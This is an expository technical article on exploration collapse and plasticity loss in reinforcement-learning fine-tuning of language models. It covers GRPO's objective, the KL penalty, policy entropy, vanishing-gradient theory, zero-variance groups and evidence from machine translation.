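# Plasticity loss and exploration collapse in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of large language models

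## How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning works, and two ways a policy can get stuck

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), based on the text so far. Developers first train it to predict large amounts of text, then usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and an optimiser changes the network's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Researchers call the model in this setting the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token or whole answer. In mathematics and programming, the score often comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right, a variant called reinforcement learning with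 verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Such training raises accuracy, but it also tends to narrow what the policy writes. Its answers to a given problem concentrate around the mode, the most probable answer or pattern of answers, and after a while further training changes little. Two different faults can cause this. In exploration collapse, the policy's samples have become so alike that they contain no new behaviour to reward. In plasticity loss, the network has become worse at learning, even when given good examples. More varied samples help with exploration collapse but do little for a network that can no longer learn from them.

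### One training step

Many RLVR recipes use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Under GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to the same problem. In the example used here, it writes eight answers to "How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 but not by 9?", for which the right answer is 22. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also use groups of eight in *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR*, while the DeepSeekMath team used 64.

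A checking program reads the final number in each answer. Suppose two answers end in 22 and the other six are wrong, most of them ending in 33, the count of all multiples of 3. The correct answers get a reward of 1 and the others 0, so the group's average is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.433. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This gives +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token gets the advantage of its answer, so a sensible opening line in a wrong answer is penalised along with the rest. The optimiser then moves the parameters along the policy gradient, the direction that makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less probable. The updated policy writes the next batch of answers.

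In full, GRPO maximises

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]
$$

with

$$
r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.
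$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, q is the problem and G is the group size. $o_i$ is the i-th answer, $L_i$ is its length in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its t-th token and $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before that token. $R_i$ is the answer's reward and $\hat A_i$ is its advantage. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over problems and sampled groups. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy under training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the copy that generated the answers. $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, so it is 1.1 when the updates since sampling have made the token ten per cent more probable.

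Dividing by length and dividing by standard deviation are both contested. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that dividing by length gives short correct answers larger updates and long wrong answers a milder penalty, and that dividing by the standard deviation favours problems on which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. If only one of the eight answers had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65 instead of 1.73. If none had been right, every answer's advantage would have been zero.

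The "min" and "clip" operations limit how far training on one batch of samples can push a token's probability. With ε at 0.2, a token with positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20 per cent, and a token with negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20 per cent. Because the limit is relative, it restricts increases more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* (2025), a recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at 0.01, which has a ceiling of 0.012, and a token at 0.9, which has a ceiling of 1.08 and so can never reach it. Clipping has no effect at the first update after sampling, when $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ are still identical and every ratio is 1. The DeepSeekMath team made a single update per batch of samples, and the DAPO team made sixteen.

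The last term is the KL penalty. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually the one from which training started; unlike $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, it does not follow the policy from step to step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. At one position in the text,

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)},
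$$

where a runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two policies agree. In practice DeepSeekMath's version estimates it from the sampled token alone, as $x-\log x-1$ with $x=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, a quantity that is never negative. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. It was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, and at zero the penalty disappears.

### Policy entropy and pass@k

Policy entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. At one position it is $-\sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\log\pi_\theta(a)$, in nats when the logarithm is natural. If only two tokens are possible, the entropy is 0.693 nats at probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.056 nats at 0.99 and 0.01. Eight draws all agree less than 1 per cent of the time under the even policy and 92 per cent of the time under the peaked one. A KL penalty can hold entropy up. If the reference policy is the even one, a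 policy that has moved to 0.99 and 0.01 incurs a penalty of β times 0.637 at that position.

Not all papers measure the same entropy. The training logs in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) average it over tokens, whereas Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, sums it over the whole answer. A 1,000-token answer averaging 0.056 nats per token has a whole-answer entropy of about 56 nats, so a great many distinct texts remain possible, though they may differ only in wording. Neither measure shows whether the probable answers are correct, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* also notes.

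The usual measures of correctness are pass@1, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent samples is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a success rate of 5 per cent gives a pass@8 of 34 per cent. Benchmarks average over many problems, so two policies with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@k. A policy that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@8 of 99.6 per cent. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50 per cent on both. Researchers therefore take it as a sign of narrowing when training raises pass@1 but lowers pass@k at large k.

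The standard formula for estimating pass@k from N samples, of which c are correct, is $1-\binom{N-c}{k}/\binom{N}{k}$, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). For the eight answers above, two of them correct, it gives a pass@4 of 0.79. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.25 for p in the simpler formula $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 0.68. This simpler method underestimates pass@k on average.

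### Why the KL penalty was standard, and why many recipes dropped it

The penalty was already standard in training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answer people would prefer. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) lowered each reward by β times the log-ratio of the answer's probabilities under the trained and original models. They intended the penalty to act as an entropy bonus and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

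*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provided evidence for the worry about validity. Researchers trained policies at a range of penalty strengths and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

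A checking program removes most of that danger, since 22 is the right answer however oddly the policy arrives at it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* made this argument in March 2025 and set β to zero, which also saves the memory and computation the reference policy would use. The DAPO team dropped the penalty the same month because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. Mistral found in *Magistral* (2025) that the penalty mainly hindered training. Shen and colleagues were still training without it in 2026.

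Ziegler and colleagues gave two general reasons for the KL penalty, and the argument from checkable rewards answers only one of them. The other is that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and whether that is useful does not depend on where the reward comes from. DAPO and *Magistral* raised the upper clipping limit to keep entropy up, but low entropy remains a concern. *ReToolSQL* (2026) reports that policy entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps in a run on database queries without the penalty. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's researchers kept a very small penalty (β = 0.0001) and argued that the case for removing it fits base models better than models that SFT has already taught to reason. They also found that the KL term can come to dominate the objective over a long run and shrink the updates, so they periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the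 trained one.

### When the gradient vanishes

If all eight answers to the counting problem get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Such a zero-variance group adds nothing to the policy gradient, and only the KL term, if the recipe has one, still acts on the parameters.

All eight answers may be correct. A policy that answers 22 every time has low entropy on this problem and receives no gradient from it, but this is not a fault. In the DAPO runs, the number of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training. If a policy has stopped changing, one should therefore check its reward before diagnosing a fault.

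All eight may also be wrong because the problem is too hard. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the DAPO problem set with 32 attempts per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens, and it produced at least one correct answer on fewer than half of the problems. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) calls problems "hard" only if their pass@512 is near zero. Learning stalls on these problems, but the policy has not necessarily collapsed, because its wrong answers may still vary widely.

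In exploration collapse, a policy's sampled answers become nearly identical. Suppose earlier training rewarded the quick routine of dividing 99 by the given number and reporting the result. The policy now applies that routine to this problem and answers 33 in all eight samples. The correct method still has some probability, say one in ten thousand, but at eight samples per visit, the problem would have to come up about 1,250 times before one correct answer could be expected. Until a correct answer is sampled, no update can reward the method. The DAPO team saw a similar pattern in its early runs, where entropy dropped quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. Shen describes a related trap, in which updates keep reinforcing the best of the policy's samples and leave it producing answers in the right format with the wrong result.

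A network that has lost plasticity may sample widely and sometimes produce the correct answer, 22. That answer receives a positive advantage and the optimiser updates the policy, but the policy improves less than it would if the network had kept its plasticity.

### Where the idea of plasticity loss came from

Researchers found this second fault in networks trained on games, simulated robots and image recognition. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues studied agents that overfit their earliest experience. They let an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

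Their next experiment tested whether the problem lay in the data an agent collected or in its ability to learn from that data. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a freshly initialised copy given all of its data learned quickly and approached the best attainable score. The first agent had therefore collected adequate data but could not use it. Periodically resetting part or all of the network, while keeping the stored data, improved results on Atari games and robot control.

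Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, turned the idea into a measurement. Take a checkpoint with parameters $\theta_t$, give it a new learning task drawn at random, run the optimiser for a fixed budget (2,000 steps in their experiments) and record the remaining error. Plasticity is

$$
\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)=b-\mathbb{E}_{\ell}\big[\ell(\theta_t^*)\big],
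$$

where ℓ is the error on the new task, $\theta_t^*$ the parameters after the extra training and b a fixed baseline. The change $\mathcal{P}(\theta_t)-\mathcal{P}(\theta_0)$ is negative when a network has lost plasticity since the start of training. Catastrophic forgetting is a different matter, since it concerns performance on old tasks. Nor does the definition make the loss permanent: as *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) remarks, a network can in principle pass through a region where optimisation is slow and come out again.

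In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long sequence of tasks, each of which required telling two classes of image apart. Accuracy reached up to 88 per cent on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it was near or below that of a linear model. They also trained a simulated ant to walk with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode, although its environment had not changed, and most of the network's units had gone dormant. Reinitialising a small fraction of little-used units throughout training largely prevented the decline.

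Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, confirmed the effect for PPO in small maze tasks. Networks carried over from earlier rounds did worse than networks with freshly reset weights, even when the new mazes came from the same distribution as the old ones.

All of this work used networks far smaller than a language model, and the reinforcement-learning experiments started from random weights. RLVR starts from a pretrained model and changes it in small steps. The earlier results make plasticity loss plausible in RLVR but do not establish that it happens there.

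### An observation that tells the two apart

The test is adapted from Nikishin and colleagues' data swap. It compares a policy that has stopped improving with the checkpoint from which its reinforcement learning began. Both are trained on the same correct answers from an outside source, with the same optimiser and number of steps, to see how well each learns them. The starting checkpoint replaces the fresh network because a language model with random weights could not do the mathematics. If the stuck policy learns the answers about as well as the checkpoint, its network can still learn, and the problem was what it sampled. If it learns them clearly less well, the network has lost plasticity.

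A poor result from training on outside answers can have causes other than damage to the model. These answers may be very improbable under the policy, and *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) warns that training on them directly can make the policy drift and destabilise the run. Qu and colleagues had the same trouble with models that showed no sign of damage, which is why the result should be compared with the starting checkpoint's. Even in that comparison, the stuck policy begins at a disadvantage. It has concentrated its probability elsewhere and is likely to give the outside answers less probability than the starting checkpoint does, so it would need more training to learn them even if it learned at the same speed.

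Having the model write some or all of the good answers itself reduces this problem. Qu and colleagues put the opening of a human solution into the prompt and let the policy write the rest, after which it began to earn rewards on problems it had never solved. The *Reuse your FLOPs* experiments mainly used correct answers that the starting model had produced after repeated sampling, so the text was closer to its usual output.

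In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), a run that mixed in outside reasoning from the beginning kept its entropy up and earned higher rewards than an ordinary run, whose entropy approached zero after about 200 steps. This is good evidence that outside answers sustain exploration. It doesn't show whether the ordinary run's network could still have learned from such answers if they had been added at the end.

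Both faults can also occur in the same run. Nikishin and colleagues observed that an agent that learns badly collects worse data, and Dohare and colleagues warn that in reinforcement learning the ability to learn is confounded with the ability to generate informative data. A collapsed policy can also hide a damaged network, because we can't tell how well a network would learn from a gradient if it receives none.

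## Theory: why a peaked policy receives little gradient

A policy that gives almost all its probability to one answer learns slowly about the others, even when one of them is better. This is partly because it rarely samples them. But learning is still slow when the optimiser uses the exact average gradient instead of samples, because the function that turns the network's outputs into probabilities also slows it.

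### The gradient for one choice

For each possible next token the network outputs a number, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$
\pi(a)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.
$$

Take a single choice among a few actions, where action a earns the reward r(a) and the policy's expected reward is $V=\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)$. Raising one logit raises that action's probability and lowers all the others:

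$$
\frac{\partial \pi(b)}{\partial z_a}=\pi(b)\big(\mathbf 1[a=b]-\pi(a)\big),
$$

where $\mathbf 1[a=b]$ is 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by r(b) and summing over b gives

$$
\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_a}=\pi(a)\,r(a)-\pi(a)\sum_b\pi(b)\,r(b)=\pi(a)\big(r(a)-V\big).
$$

The last bracket is the action's advantage, with the expected reward as the baseline. The gradient for each logit is therefore the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao et al., 2020) builds its analysis on this formula. For decisions made in sequence, such as choosing the tokens of an answer, the paper's version also multiplies by how often the policy reaches each decision.

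Suppose a policy chooses among three approaches to a problem. Approach A leads to the right answer half the time, B always and C never, so their expected rewards are 0.5, 1 and 0.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C | Length of gradient | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.167 | −0.167 | 0.236 | 1.10 |
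| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.005 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.985 | −0.005 | +0.015 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.11 |

The first two rows have the same expected reward and the same advantage for B, 0.5. But the gradient on B's logit is 33 times smaller in the second row because B's probability is 33 times smaller.

When the policy learns from samples, this small average comes from rare large updates. If the policy in the second row samples B, that sample gives B's logit a gradient of 0.495. This happens on average once in a hundred samples, and the other ninety-nine contribute almost nothing to B's gradient. A group of eight samples contains at least one B less than 8 per cent of the time.

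### Trapped and finished policies can have the same gradient

The policy in the table's third row has nearly finished learning, and its gradient is also small, though somewhat larger than that of the policy stuck on A. If its probability of choosing B rose slightly, to 0.992, the two gradients would be about equal in length. The size of the gradient therefore can't be used to tell whether a policy is trapped or finished.

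Mei and colleagues (2020) proved an inequality that makes the ambiguity exact. If $a^*$ is the best action, then

$$
\|\nabla V\|\ \ge\ \pi(a^*)\,\big(r(a^*)-V\big).
$$

Dividing the gradient's length by the probability of the best action thus gives an upper bound on how much reward the policy is missing. For the policy that favours B, the bound is 0.019, so that policy must be close to optimal. For the policy that favours A, the bound is 0.71, which is consistent with the 0.5 it is missing. We usually don't know the best action's probability during training, so in RLVR the average reward remains the better guide.

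### Shen's entropy bound

Shen connects the gradient to entropy directly. The result is that

$$
\|\nabla V\|\le 2\,\mathcal H(\pi),
$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the policy's entropy over the whole answer. For one choice with rewards between 0 and 1, the reason is short. An action's advantage can't be larger in size than 1 − π(a), because the part of the average that comes from the action itself cancels out. Each logit's gradient is then at most π(a)(1 − π(a)). Since 1 − x is never more than −log x, these quantities add up to no more than the entropy. Longer answers add up the same way, position by position.

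Shen's bound assumes a tabular policy, with a separate logit for every combination of preceding text and next token, and applies to the gradient of the true expected reward, not an estimate from samples. The published proof also omits a factor for the size of the advantages. The bound holds without this factor when the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end of the answer, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation can produce advantages well above 1, which loosen the bound accordingly.

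The entropy bound's main weakness for language models is that their answers are long. A 5,000-token answer with an average entropy of 0.02 nats per token would look like entropy collapse in a training log. But its total entropy is 100 nats, so the bound allows a gradient norm of up to 200. The bound adds nothing here, because with a final reward of 0 or 1, the norm of the gradient on the logits can't exceed 100 at any entropy. Each position adds at most 2 to the squared norm, and √(2 × 5,000) is 100. For the entropy bound to limit the norm to 0.02, the whole answer would need an entropy of 0.01 nats, or two millionths of a nat per token.

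Shen also derives a ceiling on the missing reward from the size of the gradient, and it suffers from length even more. If the gradient is no longer than ε, the policy's expected reward on a problem falls short of the optimum by at most

$$
\frac{\varepsilon\,\sqrt{H}\,|\mathcal D|}{\pi(\text{best answer})},
$$

where H is the maximum length in tokens, $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of problems, and the denominator is the probability of the likeliest optimal answer as a complete text. In a policy with 100 nats of entropy a typical text has a probability of around $e^{-100}$. Unless one optimal text is far more probable than that, the ceiling is far above 1, the most that a policy could be missing anyway.

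The bound also applies to the gradient on the logits, whereas an optimiser changes the network's weights. A small gradient on the logits can become a larger one on the weights if the logits are very sensitive to the weights. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's step by a running measure of that weight's recent gradients, so gradients that have all shrunk by the same factor can still produce steps of about the original size. In one measured case, by contrast, large gradients accompanied small weight changes.

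Shen's experiments support a link between entropy and progress. When GRPO trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the MATH problem set, the model lost most of its entropy within about 175 steps, and its test score levelled off at around the same point. A run with AEnt, Shen's method for controlling entropy, kept improving. However, the inequality is too loose to explain this link.

High entropy does not guarantee a useful gradient either. Mei and colleagues (2020) give an example with three actions, whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4 and whose probabilities are 2ε, ½ − 2ε and ½. With ε at 0.001, the entropy is about 0.71 nats, because the probability is split almost evenly between the two actions with the lower reward. The expected reward is almost a full point below the maximum, yet the gradient has a length of only 0.0024.

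### Little variation in reward, little gradient

What the poor actions in that example have in common is their reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, were the first to state the problem for language models in these terms. They proved that for a prompt x,

$$
\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\ \le\ 6\,L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}.
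$$

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the answer's length and σ(x) is the standard deviation of the reward across the policy's answers to x. The factor γ measures how strongly the logits can respond to a small change in the weights. If nearly all answers earn the same reward, whether high or low, shifting probability from one to another barely changes the average reward.

Unlike Shen's theorem, this one covers real network weights, and it depends on how much the rewards vary, not on how much the texts vary. It therefore applies even to a policy with 100 nats of entropy if all its answers are wrong. It also applies to a nearly deterministic policy, which nearly always earns the same reward. Razin and colleagues thought this second case unlikely to matter for language models, whose outputs were seldom that predictable in 2023. It has become more relevant with later RLVR runs, in which entropy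 approached zero within a few hundred steps. The inequality gives a weak numerical estimate, because its constant is already 30,000γ at 5,000 tokens. It establishes that the gradient must eventually vanish, but experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

Razin and colleagues explain that Adam does not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, in which all prompts contribute to the same shared weights. A prompt whose answers vary little in reward contributes little compared with the others, and rescaling the sum does not change its relative contribution. If the policy were a table with a separate logit for each prompt and answer, Adam could rescale each logit's gradient separately and undo much of the shrinkage.

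The first experiments used the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, the reward for many prompts barely varied under the starting model, even though the average reward was low. On these prompts, the model typically continued the input text instead of doing the task. On question answering about stories, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and how much that reward changed in training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and 0.05 for SFT. Reinforcement learning thus tended to change rewards more on prompts where they already varied.

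That correlation might only reflect poor sampling. To rule this out, the researchers used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained networks to spread their probability over several randomly chosen labels per example, then rewarded a single label. On examples where the rewarded label was not one the network had learned to give, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients and Adam. SFT on the same labels quickly reached the maximum reward.

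The networks therefore failed because the policy gradient was too small. They had not lost plasticity, since they readily learned the right label from a different training signal. Nor was the problem exploration in the usual sense, because the exact gradient accounts for every label. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning takes time of at least order 1/σ², while SFT takes at most order log(1/σ). At σ = 0.01, ignoring constants, these bounds are 10,000 and about 5.

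On the story questions, higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy bonus all left the training reward at or below the default setting's 0.10. SFT before reinforcement learning raised it to 0.54. On at least one dataset, SFT with 40 per cent of the steps and 1 per cent of the labelled prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after full SFT. This suggests that SFT helped largely by giving reinforcement learning some variation in reward to learn from.

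### What a group of answers contributes

GRPO estimates the gradient from small groups of sampled responses, so a problem can yield no gradient even if its expected gradient isn't zero. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens, to explain why longer SFT led to worse results in their reinforcement-learning runs.

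Let each of g independent answers be right with probability p and earn 1 or 0. If S of them are right, the group's average is S/g, and the variance of its rewards is (S/g)(1 − S/g). The expected value of S/g is p, and the expected value of its square is p² + p(1 − p)/g. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$
\mathbb E[\text{variance within a group}]=p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}.
$$

A zero-variance group arises when all the answers are right or all are wrong, which has the probability

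$$
p^g+(1-p)^g.
$$

With groups of eight and a success rate of 25 per cent, 10 per cent of groups are wasted. The share rises to 50 per cent when the success rate falls to 8.3 per cent, and to 85 per cent when it falls to 2 per cent. The formula is symmetrical, so a success rate of 98 per cent also wastes 85 per cent of groups, though there is little left to learn then.

| Group size | Success rate at which half the groups have zero variance | Share of zero-variance groups at p = 0.02 |
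|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.083 | 85% |
| 16 | 0.042 | 72% |
| 32 | 0.021 | 52% |
| 64 | 0.011 | 27% |

The larger groups in the table waste fewer updates, but they require more samples and do not make correct answers any more common among them. At p = 0.02, eight groups of eight and one group of 64 both contain 1.28 correct answers on average. The expected variance within a group rises only from 0.017 for a group of eight to 0.019 for a group of 64.

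These variances apply to rewards with only the group's average subtracted. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which sets the variance of the advantages to exactly 1 in every mixed group. A single right answer out of eight then counts about three times as much as it would without the division. The division does not make right answers more common, so for small p the expected update still shrinks in proportion to p.

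Both formulas apply to one problem at a time. Inserting a benchmark's average success rate underestimates the share of zero-variance groups unless all problems are equally hard. For example, if a policy always solves half its problems and never solves the rest, every group has zero variance, but inserting the average of 0.5 gives a share below 1 per cent. Aphale and Liu insert benchmark averages, so their estimate of 85 per cent for a collapsed policy is probably too low for that benchmark, and their estimates of 2 to 3 per cent for a healthier model could be far too low.

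### Why leaving a wrong answer can take so long

Researchers call a policy with nearly all its probability on one action a corner, because the possible probabilities for three actions form a triangle and such a policy lies near one of its corners. In a suboptimal corner, the best action has a positive advantage, so its logit rises. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) describes how the policy can still move further into the corner, even with exact gradients.

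In the three-approach example, let the probabilities of A, B and C be 0.98, 0.002 and 0.018. The useless approach C lowers the expected reward to 0.492, slightly below A's 0.5. A therefore has an advantage of only 0.008, but its logit moves by 0.98 times that, or 0.0078. B has an advantage of 0.508, but its logit moves by only 0.002 times that, or 0.0010. Because A's logit rises almost eight times as fast as B's, B's probability falls, even though B is the best approach and its logit is rising.

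This push fades as C's probability approaches zero. With only A and B left, B's probability p initially grows at a relative rate of about p. B takes roughly 100 units of training time to catch up with A from p = 0.01, and roughly 10,000 from p = 0.0001. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so this time grows exponentially with the gap between the logits of A and B.

A small difference in the initial probabilities can determine whether a policy reaches such a corner. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, studied in both papers, the policy starts with a probability of 0.94 on the worst action. If the best action has 0.05 and the second-best 0.01, training converges quickly. Swapping these two probabilities makes the second-best action's logit initially rise more than four times as fast as the best one's. The policy then moves toward the corner where the reward is 0.9, and Mei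 and Osband report that it took more than 7,000 iterations to leave.

With exact gradients it does always get out. Mei and colleagues (2020) proved that for a single choice the missing reward after t steps is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability that the best action has had during training. If c is 0.01, the guarantee of coming within 0.1 of the optimum takes effect only after 500,000 steps. Decisions in sequence can be far worse. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, showed that the number of steps can be as large as

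$$
\frac{1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{\Omega(1/(1-\gamma))}},
$$

where η is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of situations the policy can face, and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards matter (γ is here the discount factor on later rewards). The Ω stands for growth at least in proportion. This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable start. It is a worst case, however, and gives no reason to think that mathematics problems or programming tasks behave like it.

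How much of this carries over to RLVR depends on what counts as an action. If each complete answer is one action and the rewards are only 0 and 1, no answer is worse than a wrong one, so no third answer can push the policy further toward a wrong answer. The correct answer's probability still grows, but slowly. If the actions are opening lines or methods, their chances of success can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so a mediocre method can gain probability when a worse one fails, as A did from C.

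A language model also shares its weights across all prompts, so training on one problem can pull the policy out of a corner on another, or push it further in. Mei and Osband proved that their remedy, which weakens the updates from rare bad actions, speeds up escape when every case has its own logits, but they also gave a counterexample in which it settles on a suboptimal policy when cases share parameters. In a test on handwritten digits with a shared network, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary policy gradient. Their bound on the escape time also contains one over the probability outside the corner, so a more peaked policy may still take longer to escape.

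### Committal rate

Sampling brings a further danger, which is that the policy may never try the best action again. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, introduced the committal rate to measure how quickly an algorithm brings this about. Imagine that the policy samples the same action a at every step, forever, and let $\pi_t(a)$ be the action's probability after t steps. The committal rate is the largest power α for which the remaining probability, $1-\pi_t(a)$, shrinks at least as fast as $1/t^\alpha$. Formally,

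$$
\kappa(a)=\sup\Big\{\alpha\ge 0:\ \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ t^{\alpha}\,[1-\pi_t(a)]<\infty\Big\}.
$$

Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that an algorithm is certain to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The ordinary softmax policy gradient, with positive rewards and no baseline, has a rate of exactly 1. If the policy favours one action and the others have a combined probability of 1/t at step t, the chance of sampling none of the others between steps 11 and 1,000 is 1 per cent. That chance goes to zero as training continues, so the other actions are always sampled again eventually.

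Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the softmax, has an infinite committal rate because the probability of the other actions shrinks exponentially when one action is sampled repeatedly. If that probability is $e^{-t}$ at step $t$, a policy that has sampled one action for the first ten steps has a 99.997 per cent chance of never sampling another. Natural policy gradient converges much faster than ordinary policy gradient when gradients are exact, but with sampled gradients it has some chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst. The researchers showed that any algorithm that treats good and bad actions alike can converge faster than $1/t$ or be certain of finding the optimum, but not both. They consider PPO, from which GRPO derives, a practical relative of natural policy gradient, and see this trade-off as one reason why PPO's results vary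 between random seeds.

A low committal rate is necessary but not sufficient for success. An algorithm that never updates has a rate of zero and learns nothing. GRPO comes close to this on a problem where all its groups have zero reward variance. The policy doesn't commit further, but it doesn't recover either, unless it samples a different answer or training on other problems changes the probabilities.

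### Evidence from machine translation

Researchers in machine translation encountered peaked policies before reinforcement learning on language models became common. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that reinforcement learning mainly sharpened the model's existing distribution. In their German–English experiment, average entropy per token fell from 3.45 to 2.82 nats, while the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose only from 30.31 to 30.73.

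They also simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the logits of a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten initially most probable tokens and 0 for the rest. Within 100,000 steps, the target became the most probable token only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million steps. In the real translation model, the correct token was fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it was not first.

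In another simulation, every token received the same reward, so there was nothing to learn. A single update still lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85 nats. Without a baseline, a constant positive reward reinforces whichever tokens the policy samples, and these are mostly tokens that were already probable. GRPO avoids this particular effect because equal rewards produce zero advantages.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) objected that the earlier analysis had neglected baselines and control of exploration. They confirmed that reinforcement learning sharpens the distribution but found that sharpening does not explain the gains. When they adapted a model to text from a new domain, a constant reward raised the average probability of the mode by 115 per cent without notably improving translation. Informative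 rewards raised it by 89 per cent and increased BLEU from 20.4 to 22.6, or to 24.5 with an average-reward baseline. A method that compares five samples per sentence reached 27.1. Low-ranked tokens could also rise in rank, especially when a higher temperature made the samples more varied.

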